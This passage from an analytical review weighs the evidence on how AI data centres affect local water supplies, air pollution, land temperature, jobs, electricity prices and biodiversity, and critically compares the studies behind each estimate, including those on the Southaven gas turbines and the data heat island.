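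*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu et al., 2026) reports that Google's water demand rose by more than 300 per cent between 2012 and 2024 and that the company now takes roughly a third of the city's supply. The city wants to enlarge a reservoir in Mount Hood National Forest. The reservoir is on federal land, so enlarging it requires a federal environmental review, and the city has considered asking Congress to transfer the land.

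The river is in no danger. Akinade and colleagues cite an index that measures a standard data centre's withdrawals against the flow available in a drought. It is practically zero at The Dalles and 43 per cent at Phoenix, Arizona. But The Dalles lacks the capacity to collect, treat and pipe more water, and the legal permission to expand it. These figures show one company taking a large share of a small system, which leaves less room for anyone else to grow. They do not show that any household there went short.

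Further up the Columbia, in Morrow County, nitrate from fertiliser, manure and food-processing waste has polluted the groundwater for decades. Nitrate in drinking water can be dangerous for babies. Oregon declared the area a groundwater management zone in 1990, about twenty years before Amazon began building data centres there. In 2022 the county declared an emergency after tests found nitrate above the federal limit in many private wells, and officials arranged bottled water and more testing. The same year the state fined the Port of Morrow, which runs the industrial wastewater system, $2.1 million for spreading too much nitrogen-rich wastewater on farmland.

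The size of Amazon's contribution is not well established, unlike the polluted wells and the port's violations. Its data centres take water from the port, evaporate some of it, and send the rest back to be spread on the fields with other users' water. Evaporation leaves the nitrate behind, so the concentration rises while the total stays the same. If 100 litres contain 8 milligrams of nitrate each and 75 litres evaporate, the other 25 contain 32 milligrams each, and the total is still 800 milligrams. Critics point to this rise in concentration. Although the cooling adds no nitrate, it can make the pollution worse by drawing up polluted groundwater and returning it, more concentrated, to fields that already have too much nitrate. Amazon has replied that it uses a small share of the port's water and that the problem is much older than its buildings.

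### Querétaro, Canelones and Cerrillos

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each opened a group of data centres in Querétaro, a dry state in central Mexico, between May 2024 and January 2025. The first opened during a severe drought. Campaigners accused the state of courting industry while some villages had no regular running water. The companies replied that they cool their sites mainly with outside air. Companies have continued to build in Querétaro. S&P lists Mexico among the countries where data centres will face the most water stress, but without metered figures for each site, nobody can say how much water, if any, the villages lost to the data centres.

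Uruguay's case is clearer because the dispute came before construction. Google planned a data centre in Canelones, next to Montevideo, the capital, that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, as much as 25,000 people use at home at American rates. The environment ministry disclosed the figure only after a researcher went to court. In 2023 the country had its worst drought in seven decades, and the state water company mixed salty estuary water into Montevideo's supply to keep the taps running. The data centre hadn't been built, so it played no part in the shortage. After public protest, Google redesigned the site to use air cooling. The case shows that Google was prepared to ask for this much drinking water in a country where it could run out, even though it had an alternative.

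In 2020, Chile's regulators approved a Google data centre in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, with permission to take up to 169 litres a second from the city's aquifer, or 14.6 million litres a day. The site never drew that maximum. Central Chile had been in drought since 2010, and in 2024 an environmental court partly overturned the permit because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design.

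In both countries, residents avoided a harm by objecting early. Cases like these provide little evidence of the damage data centres do once they are running, because the best-known plans are the ones that people stopped.

### Water or electricity

Google's remedy in Uruguay and Chile was air cooling, which saves water but uses more electricity. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building. Evaporating water does this with little electricity. Air cooling relies on large fans and sometimes refrigeration machines, which need more power, especially on hot afternoons. The estimates that Akinade and colleagues collected show this tradeoff.

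| Cooling system | Water used on site (litres per kWh of computing) | Site's electricity use, compared with evaporative towers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | 1.99 to 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Outside air, with some evaporation | 0.50 to 1.80 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Hybrid, with evaporation on hot days | 0.30 to 1.50 | 1.10 to 1.20 |
| Fully dry | about 0 | 1.25 to 1.40 |

A site with 100 megawatts of computing and evaporative towers that use 2 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing would evaporate 200,000 litres of water an hour. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.1, it would use 110,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in that time. Fully dry cooling would save all the water on site but increase electricity use by 25 to 40 per cent. A 25 per cent increase would add 27,500 kilowatt-hours. At 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average for American data centres based on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's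 figures, power stations would consume an extra 124,000 litres, more than half of the water saved on site. A 40 per cent increase would offset practically all of the saving.

Over a whole year, the extra energy needed to avoid evaporative cooling can be much smaller. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* compares two data centres that one company runs in Nevada, where the one that mostly avoids evaporation has a power usage effectiveness 6.4 to 10.2 per cent higher. At 10 per cent, generating the extra electricity would use about a quarter of the water saved. A hybrid system did better in a two-year trial at a US government laboratory, roughly halving a data centre's water use without using more energy.

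A town with a small treatment plant is usually better off with a dry-cooled data centre, even if total water consumption stays the same, because cooling towers mostly evaporate drinking water and power stations mostly don't. But dry cooling uses more electricity, so the loss shifts to people near the power station, which may be on a river that is also short of water. Landers (2026) reports in *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?* that experts expect this shift at a site OpenAI has proposed near Savannah, Georgia. Generating the extra electricity also causes pollution, so dry cooling pollutes less in Uruguay, which gets most of its power from wind and dams, than in a place that burns coal.

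ITIF argues that new technology will largely remove the problem because the latest chips run too hot for the old cooling methods, and the liquid systems replacing those methods need little water. Some evidence from Georgia supports this. According to a presentation by the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District (2026), water requests for sites around Atlanta with closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, are typically 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day, compared with up to 9 million for sites with evaporative cooling.

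A closed loop only carries heat from the chips to the outside of the building, where another system still has to get rid of it. Meta's new campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has a closed loop but has reserved 8 million gallons of water a day to evaporate in hot weather. The town's supplier can't deliver all of that until 2031. Liquid-cooled chips tolerate warmer water, so outside air can cool it without evaporation on more days of the year. This lowers yearly water use but can raise the peaking factor, because the remaining demand falls on fewer days.

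Data centres that reuse wastewater draw less on the drinking supply, and Amazon already does this at 24 locations. Rosa and Sangiorgio note that this wastewater would otherwise have flowed downstream to other people and ecosystems, so reusing it may help less than it appears to in a dry river basin. Akinade's team cites an estimate that a data centre's location affects the strain on rivers almost 5,000 times as much as its cooling technology does. A withdrawal of 14 million litres a day would take 0.05 per cent of the Missouri's available drought flow but would exceed that of the Salt River in Arizona.

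Some effects of water shortages do not appear in water-use statistics. Southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments, and utilities elsewhere have turned down large requests for water. A data centre denied the 6 million gallons a day it requested is recorded as using no water, although its neighbours may still be affected by a strained power grid.

### How common is it?

Nobody knows how often data centres harm a community's water. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many data centres there are, which is also uncertain. The Pacific Institute (2026) found US counts ranging from 1,479 (Department of Energy) to 4,982 (an industry directory).

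The cases that reach the press aren't a fair sample, because they come from places with a drought, a determined newspaper or a lawyer. Protests are easier to count than harm, but the counts vary. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, while Rosa and Sangiorgio cite 75 that were blocked or delayed in the same period. Many people were objecting to power lines, noise or higher bills.

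A study for the state of Virginia found that most data centres there use no more water than a large office building, less than 7 million gallons a year, according to WSB-TV. But the largest new proposals could use that much in a few days, so existing sites may be a poor guide to future ones. Operators often sign non-disclosure agreements with local governments, which makes their water use hard to check.

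Sometimes the utility itself doesn't know how much water a data centre is using. In Fayette County, Georgia, a meter failure meant that the county did not bill a data centre under construction for water it used. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* reports that the site used less than 1 per cent of the county's water production and did not affect residents' water pressure. The county was producing 17.3 million gallons a day and could produce 22.8 million, which left 5.5 million to spare. The unbilled use may not have harmed the neighbours, but the same volume could have mattered in a town with as little reserve as Norwalk.

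Akinade and colleagues compared sites by calculating the share of the local utility's peak-day capacity that each one's evaporation would take up. Across ten American sites, the share ranged from 0.2 per cent to 134 per cent, so one facility would need more water on a hot day than the whole system can deliver. The burden varies greatly, but ten sites are too few to estimate how many towns are near either end.

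Small towns are probably most at risk. The research group Next 10 found that California water districts that are small or depend on groundwater have less money, weaker water rights and fewer alternatives in a drought. Water scarcity risk is highest in the Central and Imperial Valleys, where many residents are poor or otherwise vulnerable and developers are planning at least two very large data centres.

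Poor countries may have many more cases than anyone has reported. China has more data centres than any other middle-income country, and 72 per cent of its data-centre capacity is in water-scarce regions, yet none of the best-known disputes is Chinese. Perhaps nobody there has gone short of water because of a data centre, or perhaps those who have could neither sue nor get their story published.

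## Satellite measurements and statistical comparisons around machines

The wells beside Meta's data centre in Georgia clogged soon after builders started work, but nobody had tested them beforehand, so the cause is still in dispute. Researchers can judge a machine's effects better when they have measurements from before and after it arrived, but simply comparing the two can still mislead. If a town's air gets 10 per cent dirtier in the year a factory opens, the factory may be the cause, but so may a cold winter in which households burned more fuel.

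Comparing a factory's town with similar towns that have no factory helps to separate the factory's effect on pollution from that of a cold winter. If pollution rose by 10 per cent in the factory's town and by 4 per cent in the others, the factory probably added about 6 percentage points, since the cold winter would have affected all of them. This method fails if the town was already changing faster than the others, which often happens because firms choose where to build. A company may pick a county for its data centre because the county is growing, and the new jobs might have come anyway.

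Economists try to get around this by finding a factor that affects where machines go but has no other effect on the outcome. Suppose fibre-optic cable is cheap to lay along old railway lines, and counties on those lines have two more data centres than other counties and house prices 3 per cent higher. If the railways affect house prices only through data centres, each data centre raises prices by 1.5 per cent. The estimate is wrong if the railway counties were already richer, and no statistical test can fully rule that out.

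### Coal smoke in Victorian Britain

British coal use rose from an average of 65 million tons a year in 1852–62 to 181 million in 1903–12, according to Hanlon's *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* (2016). Industry burned at least 60 per cent of it. Factories could not yet buy electricity from a distant power station, so they burned the coal in cities, within walking distance of their workers.

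Few records of the smoke itself survive, so Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, inferred how much coal each place burned from its industries and how much coal those industries typically used. Smoky places were often poor and crowded too, and poverty and crowding also kill infants. To separate out the effect of smoke, they used wind patterns as an outside factor, since the wind carries smoke towards people on one side of a mill and away from those on the other. This does not fully solve the problem, because families who could afford to leave the smoke sometimes did, and the people who stayed would have been poorer.

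They found that in 1851–60 a rise in coal use of one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a place and the average) raised infant deaths by 6 to 8 per cent. Industrial coal accounted for about a third of the extra mortality in cities. By a very rough estimate, industrial cities were probably as polluted then as those of China and India are today. In another paper, Hanlon values the lives lost to industrial pollution, as a one-time cost, at a third to all of Britain's 1900 GDP, or more.

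Hanlon also tested whether the smoke reduced the economic gains from industry. Using census records of people's occupations in 31 English cities from 1851 to 1911, he calculated how fast employment in each city should have grown, given its initial mix of industries and how fast each industry grew nationally. He then checked whether cities where coal use rose quickly fell short of that prediction. Over two decades, a city whose coal use grew one standard deviation faster than average had employment growth 21 to 26 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, a shortfall equal to about half of the average city's growth. The version he published in 2020, *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, finds that coal also slowed population growth.

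The industrial cities still gained from industry, and all but one of the 31 grew substantially, but they would have grown more with less smoke. Hanlon estimates that if coal use had grown 10 per cent less, the 31 cities would have had 1.5 million more residents by 1911. Most of those people would have been working somewhere else, so the estimate doesn't mean that Britain lost all their output. In 1871 a parliamentary commission described cheap ways for industry to use less coal, but firms mostly ignored them because coal was cheap and most of the harm fell on other people.

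The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1981 that the harm from smoke and crowding was trivial, because people kept moving to the industrial cities without employers having to pay them much extra. He concluded that workers would have borne much of the cost of stricter rules, according to the Economics Observatory, a British site that summarises research. Hanlon replies that wages can hide the damage. If smoke makes a town unpleasant, employers must pay more to attract workers, but if it also makes workers less productive, firms can't afford to pay as much. The two effects on wages offset each other, but both reduce employment.

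Hanlon has the better case, because the evidence on infant deaths doesn't rely on inferences from wages. Soldiers born in the 1890s were also shorter if they grew up where coal pollution was worse, a sign of damage to their health as children.

Parliament passed smoke laws in 1866, 1875 and 1891, but they covered only "black smoke", and factory owners avoided fines by claiming that their smoke was merely dark. A definition has also made a large difference for the polluting gas turbines that power an AI data centre near Memphis, Tennessee.

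### Gas turbines at Southaven

The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, close to the Tennessee border, and supply power to SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The first arrived in August 2025. By May 2026 the fleet had a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear reactor in the United States. Mississippi classes the turbines as mobile, which exempts them from the permit and emission limits of an ordinary power station.

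*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* uses two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide in the air above the site, because nobody publishes the turbines' hourly emissions and the nearest recently active official monitor for the gas is 25 kilometres away. Nitrogen dioxide comes from burning fuel and contributes to childhood asthma. The paper compares the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with air 10 to 20 kilometres away, giving more weight to outer areas with similar land use and traffic. It then compares this gap with the gap at the same hour on the same dates in 2024 and 2025.

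Between April and July 2026 the gap widened by 49 per cent of the earlier average near the site, with a margin of error from about 26 to 74 per cent. In August and September the increase was 2.4 times as large.

The team tested other explanations more thoroughly than most studies of this kind:

- They ranked the change against those at 655 other urban locations in the United States. Southaven's was the most unusual at any of them in any year since 2020.
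- They lined up the satellite scans by wind direction. The extra gas lay downwind of the turbines, and it followed the winds of 2026 rather than those of earlier years.
- They checked two nearby power stations, which would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the increase.
- They looked for a rise during building work before the turbines arrived, and at a large data centre under construction in Louisiana. They found none at either.

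The pollution also grew as the operator added turbines without modern controls. Taken together, this is strong evidence that the turbines caused the increase.

The team defines the hotspot as the area where the increase was at least about a fifth of the earlier average near the site. About 116,000 people live there, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Of the residents, 76 per cent are Black and 27 per cent live below the federal poverty line. In the surrounding counties, the Black share is 52 per cent in Shelby, Tennessee, and 33 per cent in DeSoto, Mississippi.

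### Four deaths a year, mostly in other states

The satellites measured only the gas. To estimate deaths, the team calculated the fleet's emissions from the number and type of turbines and put them through a model of how nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles. It estimates about 4.4 early deaths a year, which it values at $49 million. This death toll is about 1 per cent of the one that Muller's accounts imply for the grid electricity of all American data centres. A second model gives 6 deaths, and a newer estimate of how deadly particles are gives 8.5. All these figures leave out asthma, ozone and the particles that the turbines emit directly, so they probably understate the harm.

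Only 18 per cent of the deaths occur in Mississippi, while 35 per cent occur in Tennessee and 47 per cent in other states. The particles take hours to form, so half of the deaths happen more than about 150 kilometres away. Most of the people who die therefore live outside the hotspot, where residents breathe the extra nitrogen dioxide.

Selective catalytic reduction uses ammonia to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Fitting it to the turbines that lack it would prevent 88 per cent of the estimated deaths. Those turbines produced 78 per cent of the fleet's electricity between April and July but 98 per cent of its nitrogen oxides. Mississippi requires the system for a permanent power station on the same site, but not for the temporary turbines.

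Whether the system is worth its cost depends on whose deaths count and over how many years. The table gives the value of the harm avoided per dollar spent on a new turbine, with future harm discounted at 7 per cent a year. The one-year and two-year figures for Mississippi follow from its share of the deaths.

| Harm counted | One year | Two years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all states | $0.18 | $0.33 to $0.34 | $1.49 to $1.62 |
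| In Mississippi only | about $0.03 | about $0.06 | $0.27 to $0.29 |

The control system pays for itself only if regulators count the harm in every state and over the turbine's whole working life. Even with every state counted, it takes nine or ten years to cover its cost. Mississippi lets a mobile turbine stay for less than a year, and federal rules let a temporary one stay for up to two, so regulators who consider a single stay will conclude that the system costs too much. The next site's regulators can make the same calculation, so the turbine may run for 30 years without controls even though each decision looks sensible on its own.

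Turbines can move to other sites after their first use. South Australia installed nine turbines as an emergency power plant in 2017, and by 2022 private operators had moved them to two other power stations under 25-year leases. The company that leases the Southaven turbines spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts.

The obvious remedy is a standard that applies to a turbine wherever it goes. Running the cleanest turbines first would be cheaper and would cut deaths by 20 to 34 per cent without any new equipment. The current deadlines do nearly the opposite, since permission for all the turbines with controls runs out at the end of 2026, while most of those without controls can stay until between March and July 2027.

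Per unit of electricity, the turbine fleet's nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much harm to health as the grid's. But the total harm is about the same once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because the grid still includes coal plants. Buying power from the grid might therefore have moved the harm away from southern Memphis without reducing deaths. With pollution controls on every turbine, on-site power would do less harm than the grid.

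### Do data centres heat the land around them?

Another satellite study shows how badly a before-and-after comparison can go wrong without comparison places. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, took NASA's readings of land surface temperature around thousands of data centres outside dense cities, adjusted for the seasons, and calculated

rise = temperature in the month of opening − average temperature over the previous five years

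The average temperature rise was 2.07 degrees Celsius, and the largest was 9.1 degrees. The Cambridge-led team found a rise of 1 degree as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some warming up to 10 kilometres away. They calculated that 343 million people could be affected. They suggested more efficient software and hardware, which implies that they attribute the warming to heat from the computers.

Any new building would change the satellite's temperature reading, and Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers objected to the study for this reason. The blogger Masley calculated how large the effect could be. The satellite records one temperature for each square of land 500 metres across. On a sunny day a roof or car park can be 20 degrees hotter than grass, so building on a tenth of the square would raise its average by 2 degrees, even if the remaining grass stayed as cool as before.

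Masley also checked whether the computers could produce enough heat to cause the warming. A large data centre drawing 100 megawatts releases about 12.5 watts for each square metre of land within 1.6 kilometres. Warming that land by the 1.5 degrees in the study would take at least 15 watts per square metre, so the data centre could not cause that much warming even if all its heat went into the ground. In practice most of the heat rises and blows away, and Masley estimates that the data centre's heat could explain 1 to 3 per cent of the warming.

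A study in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026 added the missing comparison with control sites. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that the study tracked 12 data centres near Tokyo and a set of control sites over 13 years. After a data centre opened, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 degrees cooler by day because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. There was minimal warming at night, when heat from the computers should be easiest to detect. The temperature rises reported in the Cambridge study would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the buildings can release.

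The Japanese result undermines the Cambridge claim, but it also doesn't fit Masley's explanation, because these roofs were cooler than the fields. He admits that he can't explain why temperatures in the Cambridge study jumped in the month of opening, even though operators usually switch on their servers gradually. The smallest rise in the study was 0.3 degrees, which is also suspicious, because ordinary variation in the weather should have left at least a few of the thousands of sites cooler than their five-year average. The method may have produced some of the measured warming.

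Data centres may still heat the air. Researchers at Arizona State University measured air temperatures upwind and downwind of four sites around Phoenix and found the downwind air 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average. The largest difference was about 2.2°C (4°F), according to the university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). This is compatible with the Japanese result, because cooling fans blow heat into the air and the satellites measure the ground. Air temperature also matters more to people than the temperature of a roof. But four sites in one desert city are too few to show how common the problem is. Researchers think people in Slough, a town near London with a large cluster of data centres, are probably feeling extra heat too.

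### Jobs, house prices and water in American counties

Data centres also bring money to the places around them. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, estimated how much by comparing more than 3,000 American counties between 1995 and 2020. They used two outside factors. The first was a county's distance from the long-distance fibre network, multiplied by the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The second was the county's share of the country's urban graduates in 1980, multiplied by the growth of data-centre revenue in the rest of the world, excluding the United States. Growth abroad reflects worldwide demand for computing and has little to do with conditions in any one American county.

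The table shows their estimates for a county whose total data-centre revenue rose about 2.7-fold. The last column compares counties only with others in the same state.

| Change by 2020 | All counties | Within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +3.9% | +2.6%, could be zero |
| Construction jobs | +7.1% | +0.3%, could be zero |
| Number of business premises | +6.2% | +6.3% |
| Total income | +8.2% | +6.7% |
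| House prices | +17.7% | +13.6% |

The construction boom was around 60 per cent by 2005 and had mostly faded by 2015, but the effects on income and house prices lasted. It is less clear whether the typical resident was better off. Total wages rose by 5.9 per cent, but so did the number of tax returns, which suggests that the county had more earners rather than better-paid ones. Homeowners gained from the rise in house prices, but people who rented or hoped to buy may have lost more in housing costs than they gained in pay.

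The 1980 graduate share is a questionable outside factor, because cities with many graduates have prospered since then for many reasons besides data centres. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the two factors with terrain that made long-distance routes such as railways cheap to build, and access points to the fibre network. These did not systematically predict how counties fared before the data-centre boom, which makes the design more convincing. The researchers still found gains in jobs and income and a lasting rise in house prices.

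They also found that public water systems withdrew more water in counties where data centres grew. This finding complements the evidence from local water disputes because it doesn't depend on which cases reached the press. But the extra water may not all have gone to cooling, since counties with more residents and businesses also use more water.

Yue and Zeng found that private employment rose by 3.5 to 5 per cent in counties that received their first large data centre, as reported in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026). Ma's review of the research adds that the benefits are weaker or negligible in rural counties. Land is often cheapest in these counties, so some of the places that most want a data centre may gain the least from it.

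### Household electricity bills

Both versions of the Alvarez study find that data centres raised electricity prices, and the later one finds that the effect took time to appear. The May version puts the rise at about 0.9 per cent by 2020. The true figure is probably larger, because the same measure shows the average county's electricity price rising by only 3.8 per cent between 1995 and 2020, while American prices rose by about half. The study's formula treats very small numbers almost as plain amounts, so the 0.9 and 3.8 per cent are probably rises of 0.9 and 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

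Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, reach the opposite conclusion, estimating that data centres lowered household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Their outside factor is the length of motorway planned for each state in the 1947 interstate plan, because companies often lay fibre beside motorways. They also adjust for each state's population and output, which the motorways affected too.

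They report a 3.5 per cent fall in household rates for each doubling of data-centre capacity, with a range of 1.4 to 12.1 per cent. (Their formula gives about 2.4 per cent for an exact doubling.) For 2019 to 2024 the effect is half as large.

A new data centre can lower electricity prices because much of a bill pays for fixed costs such as power lines. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so each includes a network charge of 10 cents. If a data centre buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours and adds $10 million a year to network costs, the charge falls to about 9.2 cents for everyone. If it adds $30 million, the charge rises to about 10.8 cents.

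Watten and colleagues think the cheaper case was typical until 2024, but warn that it may not last. Gas turbines and transformers are scarce, and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. A utility may also build for data centres that never open, leaving its other customers to pay. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, but they state these risks plainly.

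| | Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Watten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Places compared | about 3,000 counties | 48 states |
| Period | 1995 to 2020 | 2015 to 2024 |
| Price | average for all customers | average for households |
| Size of data centres | revenue | computing capacity |
| Outside factors | fibre network, graduates in 1980 | motorway plan of 1947 |
| Effect on price | rise | fall |

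The difference between counties and states probably explains much of the disagreement. When Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties within the same state, the effect on electricity prices shrank from 0.009 to 0.001 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of the rise therefore comes from comparing counties in different states, whose prices can diverge for reasons unrelated to computing. California's rates, for example, rose by nearly 40 per cent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfires. But a utility often charges the same rates across many counties, so comparing counties within a state could miss an increase that everyone in the state paid.

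The evidence for a fall in rates is not strong either. The motorway plan only weakly predicts where data centres were built, and because it never changes, Watten and colleagues could not compare each state with its own past in their main estimate. When they made that comparison without the motorway plan, the effect was close to zero. They also say that data-centre growth between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's rates by 6 per cent, but that figure uses their estimate for the whole decade, and their estimate for those five years gives less than 3 per cent.

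Data centres probably had little effect on the average American household's electricity rates up to 2024, and may have lowered them slightly, but the effect could differ by region. Ma found that counties in the West where data centres expanded also gained new power stations, while those in the Northeast gained fewer than expected. These estimates are rough, but new demand is more likely to raise prices where supply can't keep up.

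Neither study covers 2025 or 2026, when demand from AI grew fastest. In February 2026 two Goldman Sachs economists predicted that rising electricity prices would most hurt people in areas with many data centres and low-income households, which spend a larger share of their money on electricity.

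## Supply-chain models and field studies: wildlife, mining and waste

Analysts can add up carbon dioxide in tonnes because a tonne warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. Harm to wildlife has no such unit because it depends on location. A server hall on a German field displaces plants and birds that also live on millions of other fields, while a nickel mine in New Caledonia, a Pacific island territory, can destroy much of the remaining range of a plant that grows nowhere else. Lapac, in *Land use in tropical regions*, quotes a researcher who estimates that the threat to the world's species per square metre is a hundred times higher in the tropics than in the countries that import from them. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a depleted aquifer can refill.

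Life-cycle studies use a unit called the species-year to add up different kinds of damage, such as the damage from acid rain and from warming. They estimate the fraction of species that a pressure will remove from an area, then multiply it by the number of species there and by how long the loss lasts. If acid rain removes 1 per cent of the 200 species on a hillside for ten years, the damage is 200 × 0.01 × 10 = 20 species-years. But one species missing for a century counts the same as a hundred species missing for a year, and a common grass counts as much as a lemur. The unit also measures local losses, so there can be 20 species-years of damage without any species going extinct.

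### A model of computing's harm to species

In 2025 Tianyao Shi, Yi Ding and colleagues at Purdue University in Indiana built FABRIC, which the university's *Purdue ECE research reveals how computing impacts global biodiversity* (2025) describes as the first model to trace harm to species through the life of a computer. The model multiplies physical quantities, such as the area of silicon in a chip, the distance it is shipped and the electricity it uses, by the pollution each typically causes per unit.

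It then sorts the pollution into three pathways. Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia make rain and soil acidic. Nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae, which use up the oxygen in rivers and lakes. Copper, nickel and leftover chemicals from chip plants poison freshwater life. Within each pathway the model converts everything to one substance, so that a kilogram of ammonia counts as 0.93 kilograms of sulphur dioxide. Finally it calculates

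harm in species-years = sum over pathways of (kilograms of pollution × species-years per kilogram)

For acidification, a later paper from the same group uses a factor of 0.000000212 species-years per kilogram of sulphur dioxide, so ten tonnes would cause about 0.002 species-years of harm.

FABRIC reports one total, the embodied index, for the one-time harm from making, shipping and disposing of the hardware, and another, the operational index, for the pollution from generating the electricity it uses. It assigns each computing job a share of the embodied index in proportion to the job's running time, so a week's work on a machine that lasts five years is assigned about 1/260 of it.

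Making the chips accounts for 55 to 75 per cent of the embodied harm to species, mostly through acidification. Electricity does far more harm than the hardware. Perlmutter, an American supercomputer with about 7,000 graphics processors, has an embodied index of 0.0002 species-years, but its electricity adds 0.0025 every year, about 60 times the hardware's annual harm when spread over its lifetime.

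The researchers also modeled Perlmutter on four different grids. In Québec, where dams supply nearly all the power, the harm from its electricity was about a seventeenth of that on the average American grid. The harm was greater on the American Midwest's grid than on Taiwan's, even though Taiwan's electricity emits more carbon, because Taiwanese power stations remove more of their acid gases. The harm in the model therefore falls on soil and lakes downwind of particular power stations.

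FABRIC leaves out mining and refining, because the supply chains are too opaque to trace, and it also leaves out land clearing. Omitting land clearing is a serious gap, since ecologists regard land use as the main cause of species loss on land. Electricity has a land footprint too, so the finding that it does more harm than hardware holds only for the kinds of pollution the model counts. The model also makes replacing old chips early look better for wildlife than it is. Newer chips do less harm per calculation in FABRIC, but it doesn't count the mines that supply the replacements.

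### Adding warming and water

Shi and Ding (2026), in *BIRDS*, applied the method to requests to language models and widened it from three pathways to nine.

| | FABRIC, 2025 | BIRDS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Devices and whole computers | One request to a language model |
| Warming and water use | Not counted | Counted |
| Main cause of harm | Acidification, for hardware | Warming, 89% over 100 years |
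| Electricity's share of harm | About 98%, for Perlmutter | More than 95% |
| Mining and land clearing | Not counted | Not counted |

Once warming was counted, acidification fell to a few per cent of the total, so most of the new figure is the carbon footprint in different units. It still ranks places differently from the carbon footprint alone. Of Norway, France, the United Kingdom and California, Norway's electricity emits the least carbon and the United Kingdom's uses the least water, but France's does the least harm to species. Norway comes second because its reservoirs lose so much water. FABRIC left out reservoir water loss when it favoured Québec.

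Shi and Ding estimate that processing 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day for a year does 0.85 species-years of harm. In May 2026, Google reported processing about that many tokens a day. They compare the harm with that of 94,378 passengers each taking a return flight between New York and London, enough people to fill about 300 airliners.

Shi and Ding's estimate of 0.85 species-years is far too low for AI as a whole. By their conversion factor, it corresponds to about 270,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas Aczel's team attributes about 40 million tonnes to AI in 2025. Applying the same factor to 40 million tonnes gives about 110 species-years from warming alone. Shi and Ding measured text requests on busy, efficient servers, counted only the electricity used by graphics processors, and left out training.

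These estimates probably also understate the share from hardware, because they count only the chips and not the circuit boards, casings or buildings. Many of the studies reviewed by Luna Carmeno and colleagues estimate that hardware and buildings account for 30 to 50 per cent of AI's life-cycle carbon. If they are right, manufacturing must cause at least 5 per cent of a harm that comes mostly from carbon.

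### Threats abroad, buyers at home

Trade-linked models start with environmental damage and trace it through supply chains to consumers. The best known is in *International trade drives biodiversity threats in developing nations*, published by Lenzen, Moran and colleagues in 2012. They took the recorded threats to 6,964 animal species from the Red List, the main international register of endangered species, and matched each threat to the industries that cause it. They then followed those industries' sales through a table of transactions between 15,909 industry sectors in 187 countries. For example, if a country's mines threaten ten species and a fifth of the mines' sales end up in goods bought in Germany, perhaps after passing through other countries, the model assigns two of the ten threats to German consumers.

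International trade caused 30 per cent of threats to species, excluding those from invasive species. Countries that were net importers of these threats caused 44 per cent of their total abroad. In net exporting countries, production for export caused 35 per cent of threats, and between 50 and 60 per cent in Madagascar, Papua New Guinea, Sri Lanka and Honduras. Japan, Germany, France and Britain threatened more species abroad than at home, but the United States did not.

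*Global Human Consumption Threatens Key Biodiversity Areas*, which uses a newer model, also attributes around a third of the potential loss of vertebrates to trade, in this case within sites of special importance for wildlife. Wiebe and Wilcove used a more concrete measure in *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation* (2025). They estimated how much range forest vertebrates lost between 2001 and 2015 because of consumption in 24 developed countries. The losses were much greater outside those countries than inside them, and mostly fell on nearby regions. On the common belief that deforestation fades as countries get richer, *Denial and Misconceptions about Tropical Deforestation* argues that Europe and the United States did not simply stop needing cleared land, because they now obtain forest products from elsewhere.

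The models are much less reliable for a single product in a single country. Wiebe and Wilcove's analysis pointed to vanilla exports to Europe and the United States as a major cause of loss in Madagascar. Researchers who work there disagreed, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Vanilla and biodiversity loss* (2026). Farmers clear the forest mainly to grow rice for themselves, and they often plant vanilla among shade trees on land that was already cleared. Vanilla income can reduce the need to clear more. The critics are more convincing here, because they know what grows where, which trade tables don't record. Lenzen's list of Madagascan goods that harm wildlife through German purchases also includes vanilla, so the high figure for Madagascar should be treated with the same caution. The broad pattern is more reliable, since several models using different data show it.

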